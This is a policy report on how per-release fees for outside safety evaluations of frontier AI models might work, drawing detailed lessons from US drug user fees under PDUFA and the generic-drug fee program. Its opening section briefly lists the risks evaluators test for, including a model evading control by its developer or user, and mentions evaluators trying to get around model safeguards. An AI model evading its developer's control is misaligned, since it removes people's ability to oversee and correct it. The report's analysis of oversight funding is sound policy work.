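# Per-release evaluation fees for frontier AI models and the lessons of US prescription drug user fees

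## What is a per-release evaluation fee, and does anyone charge one?

A per-release evaluation fee is a charge that an AI developer would owe each time it submits a model for an outside safety assessment. No US federal law imposes one. The closest long-running precedent is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply for approval of a new drug. Several proposals before Congress in late 2026 would have someone outside the company test the most capable AI models, which raises the practical question of who should pay for the testing and when.

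A developer pays a per-release evaluation fee each time it submits a model to an evaluator, the public or licensed private body that assesses the model. The evaluator receives the fee and spends it on that work. A charge with a different trigger, payer or recipient is a different instrument. A yearly charge on every large developer might raise the same sum, but it would not increase when a developer released another model. A fee paid into the general Treasury would cost the developer just as much without funding any testing.

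### What an evaluator does, and what counts as one release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and laws often define the term by the computing power used to train it. An evaluator gets access to such a model, ideally before the public does, and tries to find out what harm it could do, through misuse or on its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, gives a fairly typical list of these dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of control by its developer or user. Evaluators set the model tasks in each area, try to get around its safeguards, and watch how it behaves when it has tools and some freedom to act. Then they write a report. An assessment can also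 cover the company's records, staff and procedures for managing risk.

Testers evaluate one particular version of a model, and developers make many versions. During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. These copies are called checkpoints, and most never leave the company. A release makes a version available to outsiders. A point release updates a model that is already available, usually through further training, and usually gets a new decimal number, such as 5.1 after 5.0. A fine-tuned variant is an existing model trained further on a narrower set of data or tasks, such as legal documents. A model family is all the versions that descend from one large pretraining run, the first and broadest stage of training.

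How much a developer pays under a per-release fee depends heavily on which events count as releases. Suppose a developer brings out one new model in January, then three point releases and two fine-tuned variants by December. It would make one payment that year if the fee applied once per model family, and six if each point release and variant also counted. If the fee also covered every checkpoint that staff use internally, the developer could owe dozens of payments.

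### The argument for charging per submission, and the worry about it

A per-release evaluation fee is a type of user fee. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises Congress and federal agencies on administrative procedure, defines user fees broadly in *User Fees* (2023). Its definition covers payments for a good or service that an agency provides to the payer. It also covers payments by a company in a regulated business, either for a specific regulatory service to that company or for a regulatory program that benefits it at least in part. A per-release fee paid to a government evaluator would be a payment for a specific regulatory service. Erika Lietzan, whom ACUS commissioned to study user fees, reports in The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024) that the federal government collected $571.6 billion in user fees in 2022, more than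 three times the amount collected twenty years earlier.

One argument for charging per submission is that it is fairer to charge developers than taxpayers, since developers cause the work and profit from the release. Another is that fee revenue grows with the workload, whereas a fixed budget leaves an evaluator with less to spend on each model as the number of models grows.

An older economic argument for user fees fits AI evaluation badly. The ACUS study of the 1980s, as Lietzan summarizes it, held that when beneficiaries pay the cost of a service, the government can judge from their demand how much of it to provide. That works for national park passes. But a safety evaluation mostly protects people other than the developer, who may well prefer not to have one. If evaluation is voluntary, a developer weighing the price against its own benefit will buy less of it than the public would want.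 If the law requires evaluation, the number of submissions reflects the law and is a poor measure of demand.

The basic worry is that a fee on each submission discourages developers from submitting. A developer could hold back a small update, fold several updates into one submission, or describe a new model as a minor change to an old one. Some of this might be harmless, or even useful if it spared evaluators trivial work, but some would keep risky changes from the evaluators who are supposed to review them. ACUS asks Congress and agencies to consider such effects on payers' behavior before they set up a fee, and to consider separately whether dependence on the payers' money could bias the agency's decisions, or appear to.

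The capacity argument also has a weakness, which is that per-release fees don't fully cover an evaluator's fixed costs when developers submit fewer models than expected. In an invented example, an evaluator spends $20 million a year on staff and secure computers regardless of how many models it receives, plus $1 million on each model. If it expects 20 submissions, a fee of $2 million each covers its costs. If developers then submit only 10, it collects $20 million and spends $30 million. More generally, an evaluator with fixed costs *K* that sets its fee to break even on *N* submissions, but receives *n*, falls short by *K*(1 − *n*/*N*). Lietzan suggests that some programs need a reserve fund because collections can be hard to predict.

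Whether submission is compulsory matters legally as well as economically. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* (2019) distinguishes charges that follow from a voluntary choice, such as entering a national park, from taxes, which rest on the government's power to compel payment. An evaluation fee is clearly a voluntary charge when the developer requests the evaluation, but it falls somewhere between the two categories when the law requires an evaluation before any release. Nobody has to release a frontier model, but a company whose business is releasing them has little real choice.

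An agency that wanted to charge for model evaluations without waiting for Congress could most obviously try the Independent Offices Appropriations Act of 1952, which lets agencies set their own fees. But Lietzan notes that they may charge only a company that receives a special benefit from the agency, and a developer could fairly question whether a test that may count against it is such a benefit. Because of this limit, many modern regulatory fees have their own statutes, and a per-release fee would probably need one too. That statute would also have to specify where the money goes, because federal law by default requires agencies to deposit what they receive in the Treasury, as ACUS points out.

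### Who pays for testing now

Frontier model testing in the United States has two sources of funding. Public money pays for the government's own evaluators, and developers pay for their own tests and for testing by outside firms.

The government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. By November 2026, news reports were using a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, for what is apparently the same body. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Those concerns would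 remain whoever paid for the testing.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up voluntary government review of new frontier models before release. The order includes a clause, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The think tank argues that the administration's later actions still amount to a de facto licensing regime. If so, developers may feel unable to refuse a review, even though the order disclaims the kind of mandatory approval for which a regulator would normally charge a fee.

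Congress has mostly considered paying for CAISI out of general funds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably reorganize or close it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for it, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Later that month, the House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte to codify the center and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the amount would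 not rise if developers released models twice as often.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but would let developers ship after a deadline even if CAISI had not finished. The institute observes that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. An understaffed CAISI would miss deadlines, and developers could then release models it had not finished evaluating. This is the strongest practical reason for funding that grows with the number of submissions, though a larger appropriation would meet the same need for as long as Congress maintained it.

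The other source of money is private. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong given CAISI's work, but the criticism of companies selecting their own evaluators is fair. The federation wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose who tests them. Meanwhile, federal policy is pushing more work toward hired auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

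A developer that hires an outside firm to test each new model does, in a sense, pay per release. But it negotiates the price with the firm and can hire a different one for the next release. It could do neither if the law set the fee and someone else chose the evaluator.

### What the bills provide on fees

The version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July 2026 has the most explicit fee clause of the recent federal proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create three recurring costs for developers, none of which depends on how many models a company releases.

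| Cost to the developer | Who bears it | Who does the work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Large developers | Commerce Department | Tied to a disclosure statement, renewed at least yearly |
| Compliance audit | Large developers | An auditor the developer retains | Yearly |
| Independent verification | Very large developers | A licensed organization the developer retains | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

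"Large" here means more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

The registration fee is the only one of these that goes to the government. The bill tells the Commerce Department to collect enough to offset the cost of running the registry, and none of the money is for testing. The registry lists company names, addresses, owners and contact people but not models, so a developer with twenty releases in a year would file the same statement as a developer with one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without paying the fee, and late payment carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. For a new or substantially modified model, the developer would have to publish a report on the model and its risks but would not owe another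 payment.

The bill lets developers pay their auditors as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the audit's result. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule for the evaluators who would examine a lab and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of Politico's reporting. Such a rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still worry about next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently saw some risk here, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a yearly report to Congress on whether the verification organizations remain independent of the AI industry.

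Three newer federal proposals were under discussion by early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim and colleagues compare all three and mention no fee. The SAFE AI Act announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties but no fees. A news comparison and a press release could easily omit a cost-recovery clause, so this is weak evidence about the detailed provisions. Still, no public account of a federal AI bill describes a charge for each model submitted.

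A per-release fee would be easier to add to some of the three proposals than to others. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so the regulator could bill for each request, much as it could for a drug application. But MONITOR relies on independent verification organizations for the testing, so Congress would have to decide whether the fee went to them, the regulator, or both. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. With evaluators permanently on site, there may be no clear submission to bill for, and a yearly charge would be a more natural way to recover the cost.

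## How does the US prescription drug fee work, and why was it changed in 2017?

Congress passed PDUFA in 1992 to speed up drug reviews. At the time, the FDA had long backlogs and companies could not predict how long an approval would take, according to the American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. In return for the companies' fees, the agency accepted performance goals, mainly deadlines for finishing reviews. It negotiates these goals with the industry before each renewal of the law and sets them out in a commitment letter.

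Congress authorizes the FDA to charge the fees for only five years at a time. It has renewed that authority six times, and the current version, PDUFA VII, expires on September 30, 2027, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), a paper from the biotechnology industry's trade group. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose a program that it expected to raise about $1.56 billion in fiscal 2026. The agency and the companies therefore renegotiate the program every five years, under a deadline that neither wants to miss.

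Taxpayers also continued to fund the FDA. Each year, the agency must meet legal conditions before it can collect and spend the fees, and its financial report for fiscal 2025 documents how it met them. These conditions include "triggers", which tie the fees to a minimum level of ordinary public funding. Without the triggers, Congress could cut the FDA's public funding by the amount of the fees, and the agency would have no more reviewers than before. A fee for AI evaluations would need similar protection if it was meant to add capacity.

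### From submission to approval

Suppose a company has finished its trials of a new heart drug and applies for approval in December 2026, which is in fiscal 2027 because the federal fiscal year starts in October. The company owes $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that, $2,300,376, if it doesn't. Under the rules on the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page, studies that only measure how the body absorbs a drug don't count as clinical data when setting the fee. The company couldn't halve its bill by leaving out its trial results, because the fee depends on what approval requires.

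A company owes the fee when it submits its application. For some drugs, such as those with the FDA's "breakthrough therapy" designation, the agency lets companies submit an application in portions. The whole fee is then due with the first portion, according to the FDA's guidance to industry, *Assessing User Fees Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments of 2022* (2023). The fee pays for a review, and the company owes the same amount whether or not the FDA approves the drug.

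The FDA first decides whether the application is complete enough to review and, if it is, "files" it. If the FDA refuses to file the application, or the company withdraws it before filing, the company gets 75% of the fee back. For the heart drug, the refund would be about $3.45 million, and the FDA would keep about $1.15 million. When the company submits a corrected version, it owes the full fee again, bringing its total to one and a quarter fees, or about $5.75 million at the 2027 rate.

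The rules are more lenient after an application is filed. If the FDA reviews the application and doesn't approve it, or the company withdraws it before a decision, the company can submit another application for the same product without paying a fee. A business that licenses or buys the rights to the drug can do the same. Refunds after filing are meant to be rare. The FDA may return some or all of the fee if it did no substantial work after filing, but the decision is the FDA's alone and the company can't appeal it.

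These rules charge companies for sloppy submissions but let them address the FDA's objections for free. One payment may therefore cover several rounds of review, so the number of reviews can exceed the number of fees.

Once the FDA approves the drug, the company pays an annual program fee, which for fiscal 2027 is $416,857 for each prescription drug product. The law defines a product as a specific strength or potency in its final dosage form, so a tablet that comes in 10, 20 and 40 milligrams counts as three products. The company pays at most five program fees a year for products in a single approved application, so the fees for a drug with seven strengths would be about $2.08 million a year. At current rates, program fees add up to the original application fee after about eleven years for a drug with one strength and a little over two years for a drug with five.

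A company doesn't owe the program fee for a product that is pharmaceutically equivalent to another on the FDA's list of approved drugs, as a brand-name drug often is once it has generic competition. It also doesn't owe the fee for a product it has moved to the discontinued section of the list by October 1. To keep companies from taking advantage of that date, PDUFA VII added a rule that they owe the full year's fee if a discontinued product returns to the active list later in the year.

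### Exceptions, waivers and affiliates

The largest exception is for drugs the FDA has designated as orphan drugs, meaning drugs for rare diseases. A company pays no fee to apply for approval of one unless the application also covers a use outside rare diseases. Certain skin tests for allergies and infections are exempt too.

Other companies can ask for a waiver. The FDA may grant one if the waiver is necessary to protect public health, or if the fee would be a significant barrier to innovation because of the company's limited resources or other circumstances. It may also waive the fee for a small business submitting its first drug application. The law defines a small business as one with fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates. The company must apply in writing within 180 days after the fee is due.

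PDUFA's affiliate rule treats a company and its affiliates as one payer. Otherwise, a large drug company could set up a new subsidiary for every drug and have each one claim a waiver for its first application. Two businesses are affiliates if one controls the other, or has the power to, or if a third party controls both. A drug company that invests in a start-up without the power to control it is not an affiliate. In March, during talks on the law's next renewal, the FDA (2026) and industry discussed changes to how affiliates are treated under both the small-business waiver and the orphan exemption from program fees.

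Every exception raises the fees of the companies that do pay, as the FDA (2025) told industry negotiators that November, because of how the agency sets the price.

### How the FDA sets the price

The FDA doesn't work out what it costs to review a typical application and charge that. It starts with the total it is supposed to raise in the year, takes the part that must come from applications, and divides by the number of payments it expects:

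application fee = (share of target revenue raised from applications) ÷ (expected number of full-fee equivalents)

A full-fee equivalent is a unit for adding up payments of different sizes. An application that requires clinical data counts as one, and one that doesn't counts as a half. If the FDA refuses to file an application, or the company withdraws it before filing, the agency keeps only 25% of the fee, so the application counts as a quarter or an eighth instead.

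The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows how the fee is calculated. The base revenue, carried over from the previous year, was $1,434,377,467. The agency added about $72.2 million for inflation, $4 million for hiring and retaining staff, $4.9 million for extra positions that Congress had agreed to fund, and $40.6 million for other direct costs, which brought the revenue target to $1,556,038,000. Application fees have to supply 20% of that, or $311,207,600. The FDA expected 66.469 full-fee equivalents, the annual average for 2015 to 2024. Dividing the application-fee revenue by that average, before rounding, gives a fee of $4,682,003.

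The program fee is calculated the same way. The remaining 80% was $1,244,830,400, and the FDA expected 2,815 payments after waivers and exemptions, so each fee was $442,213.

In fiscal 2027, the application fee fell 1.7% and the program fee fell 5.7%. Base revenue, before inflation and other adjustments, still rose almost 6%, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) guesses that the fees fell because of either the FDA's large staff cuts or a recovery in fee-paying applications. It also confirms that the agency kept the ten-year average and the 20/80 split.

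The staff cuts seem the more likely explanation. Moving the ten-year window forward drops fiscal 2015, which had the highest count in the series at almost 82. Unless fiscal 2025 beat that record, the average fell, which on its own would have raised the fee, so the target revenue must have fallen too. PDUFA requires the FDA to lower its fees when it has more than 14 weeks of operating money in reserve, and an agency with many empty posts could easily build up that much.

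This formula complicates the capacity argument for charging per submission, because in the long run the fee doesn't make revenue grow with submissions. An extra application brings the FDA extra money within a single year. But when the agency next sets its rates, a higher expected number of applications lowers the fee for each one, and the expected total returns to the target.

In a separate step each year, the FDA forecasts its workload, estimates how many staff it needs, and can raise its target fee revenue if it has too few. Managers then check whether the agency could use the money. For fiscal 2025, the FDA's model estimated that its main drug center needed 23 more staff, but managers reduced that to four, at $380,675 each, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). For fiscal 2026, the adjustment was zero. The forecast covers meetings and changes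 to approved drugs as well as new applications, so work that has no fee of its own can still raise everyone's fees later.

### What changed in 2017

For its first 25 years, PDUFA raised a third of its money from fees on applications and supplements, a third from an annual fee on manufacturing sites ("establishments"), and a third from an annual fee on products. A supplement is a request to change an application that the FDA has already approved. Companies paid half the full application fee for a supplement that required clinical data, and nothing for other supplements.

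Congress renewed the law for the fifth time in 2017, as PDUFA VI. From the start of fiscal 2018, the renewal abolished the fees on supplements and manufacturing sites, replaced the product fee with the program fee, and set the 20/80 split that still applies. The share of target revenue from submission fees fell from a third to a fifth, and the rest now comes from the yearly program fee on approved drugs.

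The FDA and industry gave much the same reasons for the 2017 change. They wanted more predictable and stable revenue, and a system that was easier to run. The new system is clearly easier to run. Under the old one, the FDA had to work out each year which sites were making which products, and sometimes had to divide one site's fee among several companies. It now sends two kinds of bill instead of four.

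The case for stability rests on the fact that approved products come and go slowly. The FDA expected 2,929 program fees in fiscal 2025 and 2,815 in fiscal 2026, a change of about 4%. Application numbers are much more erratic. These are the full-fee equivalents for each fiscal year in the 2026 notice:

| Fiscal year | Full-fee equivalents |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 81.956 |
| 2016 | 70.483 |
| 2017 | 79.750 |
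| 2018 | 68.875 |
| 2019 | 80.000 |
| 2020 | 56.750 |
| 2021 | 78.875 |
| 2022 | 45.125 |
| 2023 | 49.500 |
| 2024 | 53.375 |

If the FDA set its fee on the ten-year average of 66.469 and then had a year as bad as 2022, application revenue would come in 32% below target. Applications now supply 20% of the budget, so the FDA would lose 6.4% of its total fee revenue, or about $100 million at 2026 rates. If they supplied a third, as under the old split, it would lose 10.7%. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller, because the old third also included supplements, whose numbers needn't fall in the same years. In the notation of the first section, the shortfall is *sR*(1 − *n*/*N*), where *R* is the target revenue and *s* is the share that comes from applications, which the redesign reduced.

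A reserve absorbs some of the remaining risk. PDUFA VII requires the FDA to raise its fees if its reserve falls below a minimum, now ten weeks of operations, and to cut them if it exceeds 14 weeks. The agency expected to end fiscal 2024 with 9.82 weeks' worth, so it added about $5 million to the next year's fee revenue target. The FDA could absorb a $100 million shortfall, though it would use up between three and four weeks of the reserve.

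For anyone who wants to copy PDUFA for AI models, the end of the supplement fee deserves at least as much attention as the split. In fiscal 2024, the FDA's two reviewing centers received 127 original applications and 4,685 supplements, which are requests to change an approved product, by the FDA's count for its workload forecast. That is about 37 supplements for every original application. Most were about manufacturing (3,296) or labeling (1,108). The other 281 were efficacy supplements, which typically seek a new use for a drug or a new group of patients. None of the supplements carried a fee, and a company can keep filing them while paying only its annual program fees.

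The old fee would also not have applied to most of these supplements, since it covered only those that required clinical data. But efficacy supplements often require it. If half of the 281 had owed half a fee each, they would have added about 70 full-fee equivalents, more than the 53.375 from original applications that year. So the FDA gave up what could now be a large source of revenue. *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees*, a 2024 article in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that the number of supplements was likely to keep rising.

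The FDA still charges for changes to medical devices. For fiscal 2027, the fee is $636,732 for a full application, $95,510 for one common type of supplement, and $10,188 for a 30-day notice, according to RAPS. The agency can evidently administer fees on updates, but it and the industry chose not to have them for drugs.

### Did the money become more stable?

The application fee was unstable before the redesign. In fiscal 2017, the last year of the old system, it fell by more than 14% to $2.04 million. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Forced Down For FY 2017 Due To Refund Provision* attributes the drop to a rule requiring the FDA to credit excess revenue back to the industry. Ten years later, the fee is more than twice as high, though it has not risen steadily.

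The largest increase came in fiscal 2024, when the fee rose nearly 25%, from about $3.24 million to $4.05 million. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Push Higher In FY 2024, While Biosimilar Fees Race Downward* attributed part of the increase to a drop in paying applications in fiscal 2022, when full-fee equivalents fell 43%, from 78.875 to 45.125. At the time, the FDA estimated future applications from a three-year average, so one low year strongly affected the fee two years later. The FDA (2025) later attributed most of the 2024 increase to such swings in application numbers, in data it presented to industry negotiators.

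The published counts support this. In the corrected figures, the three-year average fell from 71.875 for the 2023 fee to 60.25 for the 2024 fee. That drop alone would have raised the fee by 19%, and growth in the target revenue would have brought the total increase to 29%.

The actual increase was smaller because the FDA had made a mistake. It was supposed to reduce its counts of past applications to reflect refunds and waivers, but when setting fees for fiscal 2023 and 2024 it forgot the refunds. This inflated the counts and made the fees too low. The agency blamed staff turnover and poor documentation. Pink Sheet calculated that the correct fee would have been $404,079 higher in 2023 and $671,983 higher in 2024. Multiplying those amounts by the full-fee equivalents for each year gives a loss of roughly $56 million. An evaluator that received a dozen fees a year, instead of fifty or more,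 would be even more exposed to such an error.

For fiscal 2025 the FDA switched to a ten-year average, which its notice said was "to address volatility" in the number of applications. The resulting fee was $4.31 million, compared with the $5.07 million that a three-year average would have given.

The FDA has not been entirely consistent about why it switched to ten-year averages. In 2024 it told Pink Sheet that it wasn't trying to limit the fee increase and only wanted the best possible estimate. But in November 2025 it told the industry that the averages also helped "to mitigate application fee increases". Both statements may be true, but the two aims can conflict. If the number of paying applications has fallen for good, an average that reaches back to 2015 will overestimate future applications and so set a lower fee.

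It is unclear from the data whether that has happened. The counts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all far below the ten-year average, although they rose each year. If the FDA had still used a three-year average for fiscal 2026, it would have expected about 49 full-fee equivalents and charged $6.31 million per application. By charging $4.68 million instead, it risked collecting about $61 million less than planned, or around 4% of the total target, if applications stayed at the 2024 level. Under the redesign, application fees supply only a fifth of the target, so the FDA can afford that shortfall and use the gentler averaging method.

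The redesign could not stabilize the application fee. Having applications supply a smaller share of the budget makes the fee lower, but when the expected number of applications falls by a fifth, the fee still rises by a quarter, whether that share is 20% or 100%. A company deciding whether to apply therefore still faces a fee that depends on how many others applied in earlier years, and that rises after years with few applications.

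In negotiations in November 2025, the FDA (2025) said that the financial structure had largely worked as intended. It also said that swings in the number of applications owing a fee since about 2020 had been the biggest cause of higher application fees and had created "significant user fee collections uncertainty". I would give the second statement more weight as a guide to per-submission fees, because application fees are the only part of the program charged per submission. The yearly program fees kept the budget steady.

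### What the next renewal would change

The FDA and industry have agreed on a proposal for PDUFA VIII, which would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032. If Congress passes it, the proposal would change who pays the application fee and how much they pay. The two sides' finance negotiators met a dozen times between early November 2025 and January 8, 2026, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page. Public comments closed on October 16, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a summary by the law firm Akin.

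The most expensive one is a discount for testing drugs in the United States. A company would pay half the usual application fee if its application included data from at least one US phase 1 trial (the first stage of testing in people) that began after October 1, 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes this as an incentive to bring trials to the United States. In April, some patient and consumer groups asked the FDA why the discount would depend on phase 1, when later trials might matter more for patients' access to new drugs, and others asked how the discount would affect the agency's finances (FDA, 2026).

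If Congress keeps the present formula and the FDA counts each discounted application as half a full-fee equivalent, applicants who don't qualify for the discount would pay for it through a higher full fee. If half of all applications qualified, the full fee would rise from the 2026 figure of $4.68 million to $6.24 million, and the discounted fee would be $3.12 million. If every application qualified, the full fee would double and everyone would pay what they pay now, so the incentive works only if some companies don't get the discount.

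A ten-year average of past applications would contain no discounted ones at first. Unless the FDA adjusted for this, it would overestimate its revenue, much as it did when it forgot the refunds. The effect would probably be small in the first years of PDUFA VIII, since a drug usually takes several years to get from a phase 1 trial to an application.

Industry negotiators had resisted the discount. In February 2026 they told the FDA that it would require changes to the fee structure, and they promised a counterproposal that would not (FDA, 2026). The discount stayed in the agreement, and both major trade groups, BIO and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, now support the agreement overall, according to *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026).

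A second change would bring back a fee on supplements in one narrow case. Currently, a company can get a drug approved for a rare disease and then file a supplement to extend it to a common disease, without paying a fee for either application. The proposal would charge half the full application fee for the first such supplement. It would also limit the orphan exemption from program fees to products approved only for rare diseases.

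The FDA called this gap a "loophole" and originally wanted companies to pay the application fee when they filed the supplement. Industry negotiators rejected the term. According to the FDA's minutes, they said the law was working as Congress intended, by encouraging companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. The original exception does exist for that purpose, but it is less clear why the subsidy should continue once a company seeks a larger market. Little money seems to be at stake, since the FDA said it knew of only a few such drugs since 2018.

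The proposal would also limit the small-business waiver to companies organized under the laws of a US state. A foreign start-up with its first drug would then owe the application fee unless it qualified for another waiver or exception, or set up a US company to apply. Apart from the new orphan case, the proposal keeps the general rule from 2017 that a company can ask the FDA to approve a change to its drug without paying a separate fee.

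## Did the fees change what drug companies submitted, and when?

The fee's effect is hard to isolate because PDUFA changed several things at once in 1992. Companies began paying for applications, while the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted review deadlines. A fee alone should discourage applications, but faster reviews should encourage them because a drug that reaches the market sooner earns more. Comparing the number of applications before and after 1992 would show only the net effect.

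For most companies, faster review was probably worth far more than the fee. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that PDUFA as a whole had raised manufacturers' returns by $25 million to $39 million per drug launched, mainly through faster reviews. Even the lower figure is more than five times the highest application fee to date. ASPE, the policy office of the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, cites the estimate in its research review *FDA User Fees* (2023).

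ASPE's review cites no study that separates the drug fee's effect on submissions from the effects of the rest of the package. The evidence from generic drugs is better. Congress authorized fees for them in 2012 and redesigned those fees in 2017, when some rose, one ended and a new one began, all on the same day. The FDA also publishes monthly counts of generic companies' submissions. Those counts show clear responses in the timing of applications and in the number of changes companies submitted for approved drugs. The evidence for other responses is weaker.

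### The number of applications

The full application fee for a brand-name drug rose from $100,000 in fiscal 1993 to $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, roughly a twentyfold increase after inflation. The FDA approved an average of 34 new drugs a year in the 1990s and 41 a year from 2010 to 2018, according to research that ASPE summarizes. Approvals are an imperfect measure of applications because the FDA may have approved a larger share of them, but a collapse in applications would still have been easy to notice.

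More recently, between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2024, the fee doubled and the number of full-fee equivalents fell from about 80 to 53. But under the FDA's formula, fewer applications lead to a higher fee, so the two numbers would tend to move in opposite directions even if the fee had no effect on companies' decisions.

The count also leaves out applications that pay no fee, which helps explain why the FDA counted only about 53 full-fee equivalents among the 127 original applications of fiscal 2024. If companies shifted toward drugs for rare diseases, which are exempt, the number of paying applications would fall even if the total did not. Pink Sheet's *As Pandemic Delays Reduce PDUFA Revenues, US FDA Slows Fee-Related Spending* reported that applications delayed by the pandemic were the suspected cause of one large drop in revenue.

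Fiscal 2024 is a slightly better test, because the fee rose by 25% that year. Paying applications increased by 8%, which doesn't fit a strong deterrent effect, though one year is weak evidence.

The fee is also small compared with the cost of developing a drug. ASPE estimates that user fees make up about 1% of the development cost of a new drug, 0.5% for a complex medical device and 2% for a preventive vaccine, counting failed projects and the cost of capital. ASPE infers from the size of the fees that they probably don't often determine whether a company brings a product to market, but it didn't study companies' decisions.

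By the time a company applies, though, it has already spent most of the development money. Ignoring other remaining costs, applying then makes sense when *pV* > *F*, where *p* is the chance of approval, *V* is the expected profit after approval and *F* is the fee. With an 80% chance of approval and a fee of $4.6 million, the fee would deter applications only for products worth less than $5.75 million. Few new drugs that have made it through their trials are worth so little, but a new version of an old drug might be. A start-up might also struggle to find the cash even for a promising product, which is one reason for the small-business waiver.

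Margins are thinner for generics. ASPE puts the average cost of developing one at $7.06 million in 2022 dollars. Using data from 2013 to 2021, it estimates that the fee made up 1.7% of the development cost, with a range from 0.2% to 7%. The fee has since risen to $358,247 for fiscal 2026 (FDA, *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025), about 5% of that average cost.

Generic applications fell from 1,306 in fiscal 2017 to 600 in fiscal 2025 (the latter figure is from Lachman Consultants' *AAM Meeting Tidbits from Day 1 OGD*, 2025). Here too, the number of applications partly determines the fee, because application fees must supply a third of the generic program's revenue. Lachman Consultants' *GDUFA Fees Announced for FY 2027* (2026) attributes that year's further increase of $17,437 to the low number of applications. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Generic Drug Approvals, Other Actions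 Declined As Approval Times Climbed* points to consolidation and other changes in the industry as reasons for the decline in applications. The fee may still have deterred companies from submitting some generics with very small markets, but nobody has measured how many.

### Rushing to beat a fee increase

The generic application fee rose by 144% on October 1, 2017. Pink Sheet's *Is ANDA Bolus Coming As Higher User Fees Loom?* had reported that some observers wondered whether companies would rush to avoid the increase. Companies did rush, and the FDA received 73 generic applications in August, 216 in September and 65 in October.

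The table compares August and September in five years. The counts come from FDA's *Activities Report of the Generic Drug Program (FY 2017)* and the reports for fiscal 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2024.

| Year | Fee change on October 1 | Applications in August | Applications in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Up 144% | 73 | 216 |
| 2018 | Small rise | 97 | 99 |
| 2019 | Small fall | 44 | 66 |
| 2020 | Moderate rise | 45 | 89 |
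| 2024 | Large rise | 32 | 140 |

The timing of generic drug applications is good evidence that companies respond to the fee. The two busiest Septembers in the table came just before the two largest fee increases, and the quietest came just before the only decrease. One busy September wouldn't be proof on its own, because generic companies also submit in bursts when no fee is about to change. They submitted 235 applications in December 2016 and 197 in March 2017, perhaps to meet their own year-end targets.

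From April to August 2017, the FDA received an average of 71 generic drug applications a month. In September, it received about 145 more than that. Applications then fell 20%, from 1,306 in fiscal 2017 to 1,044 in fiscal 2018. The September rush could account for the entire drop, which might otherwise suggest that companies gave up on products after a large fee increase. If the extra 145 applications had arrived in fiscal 2018 instead, the totals would have been 1,161 and 1,189.

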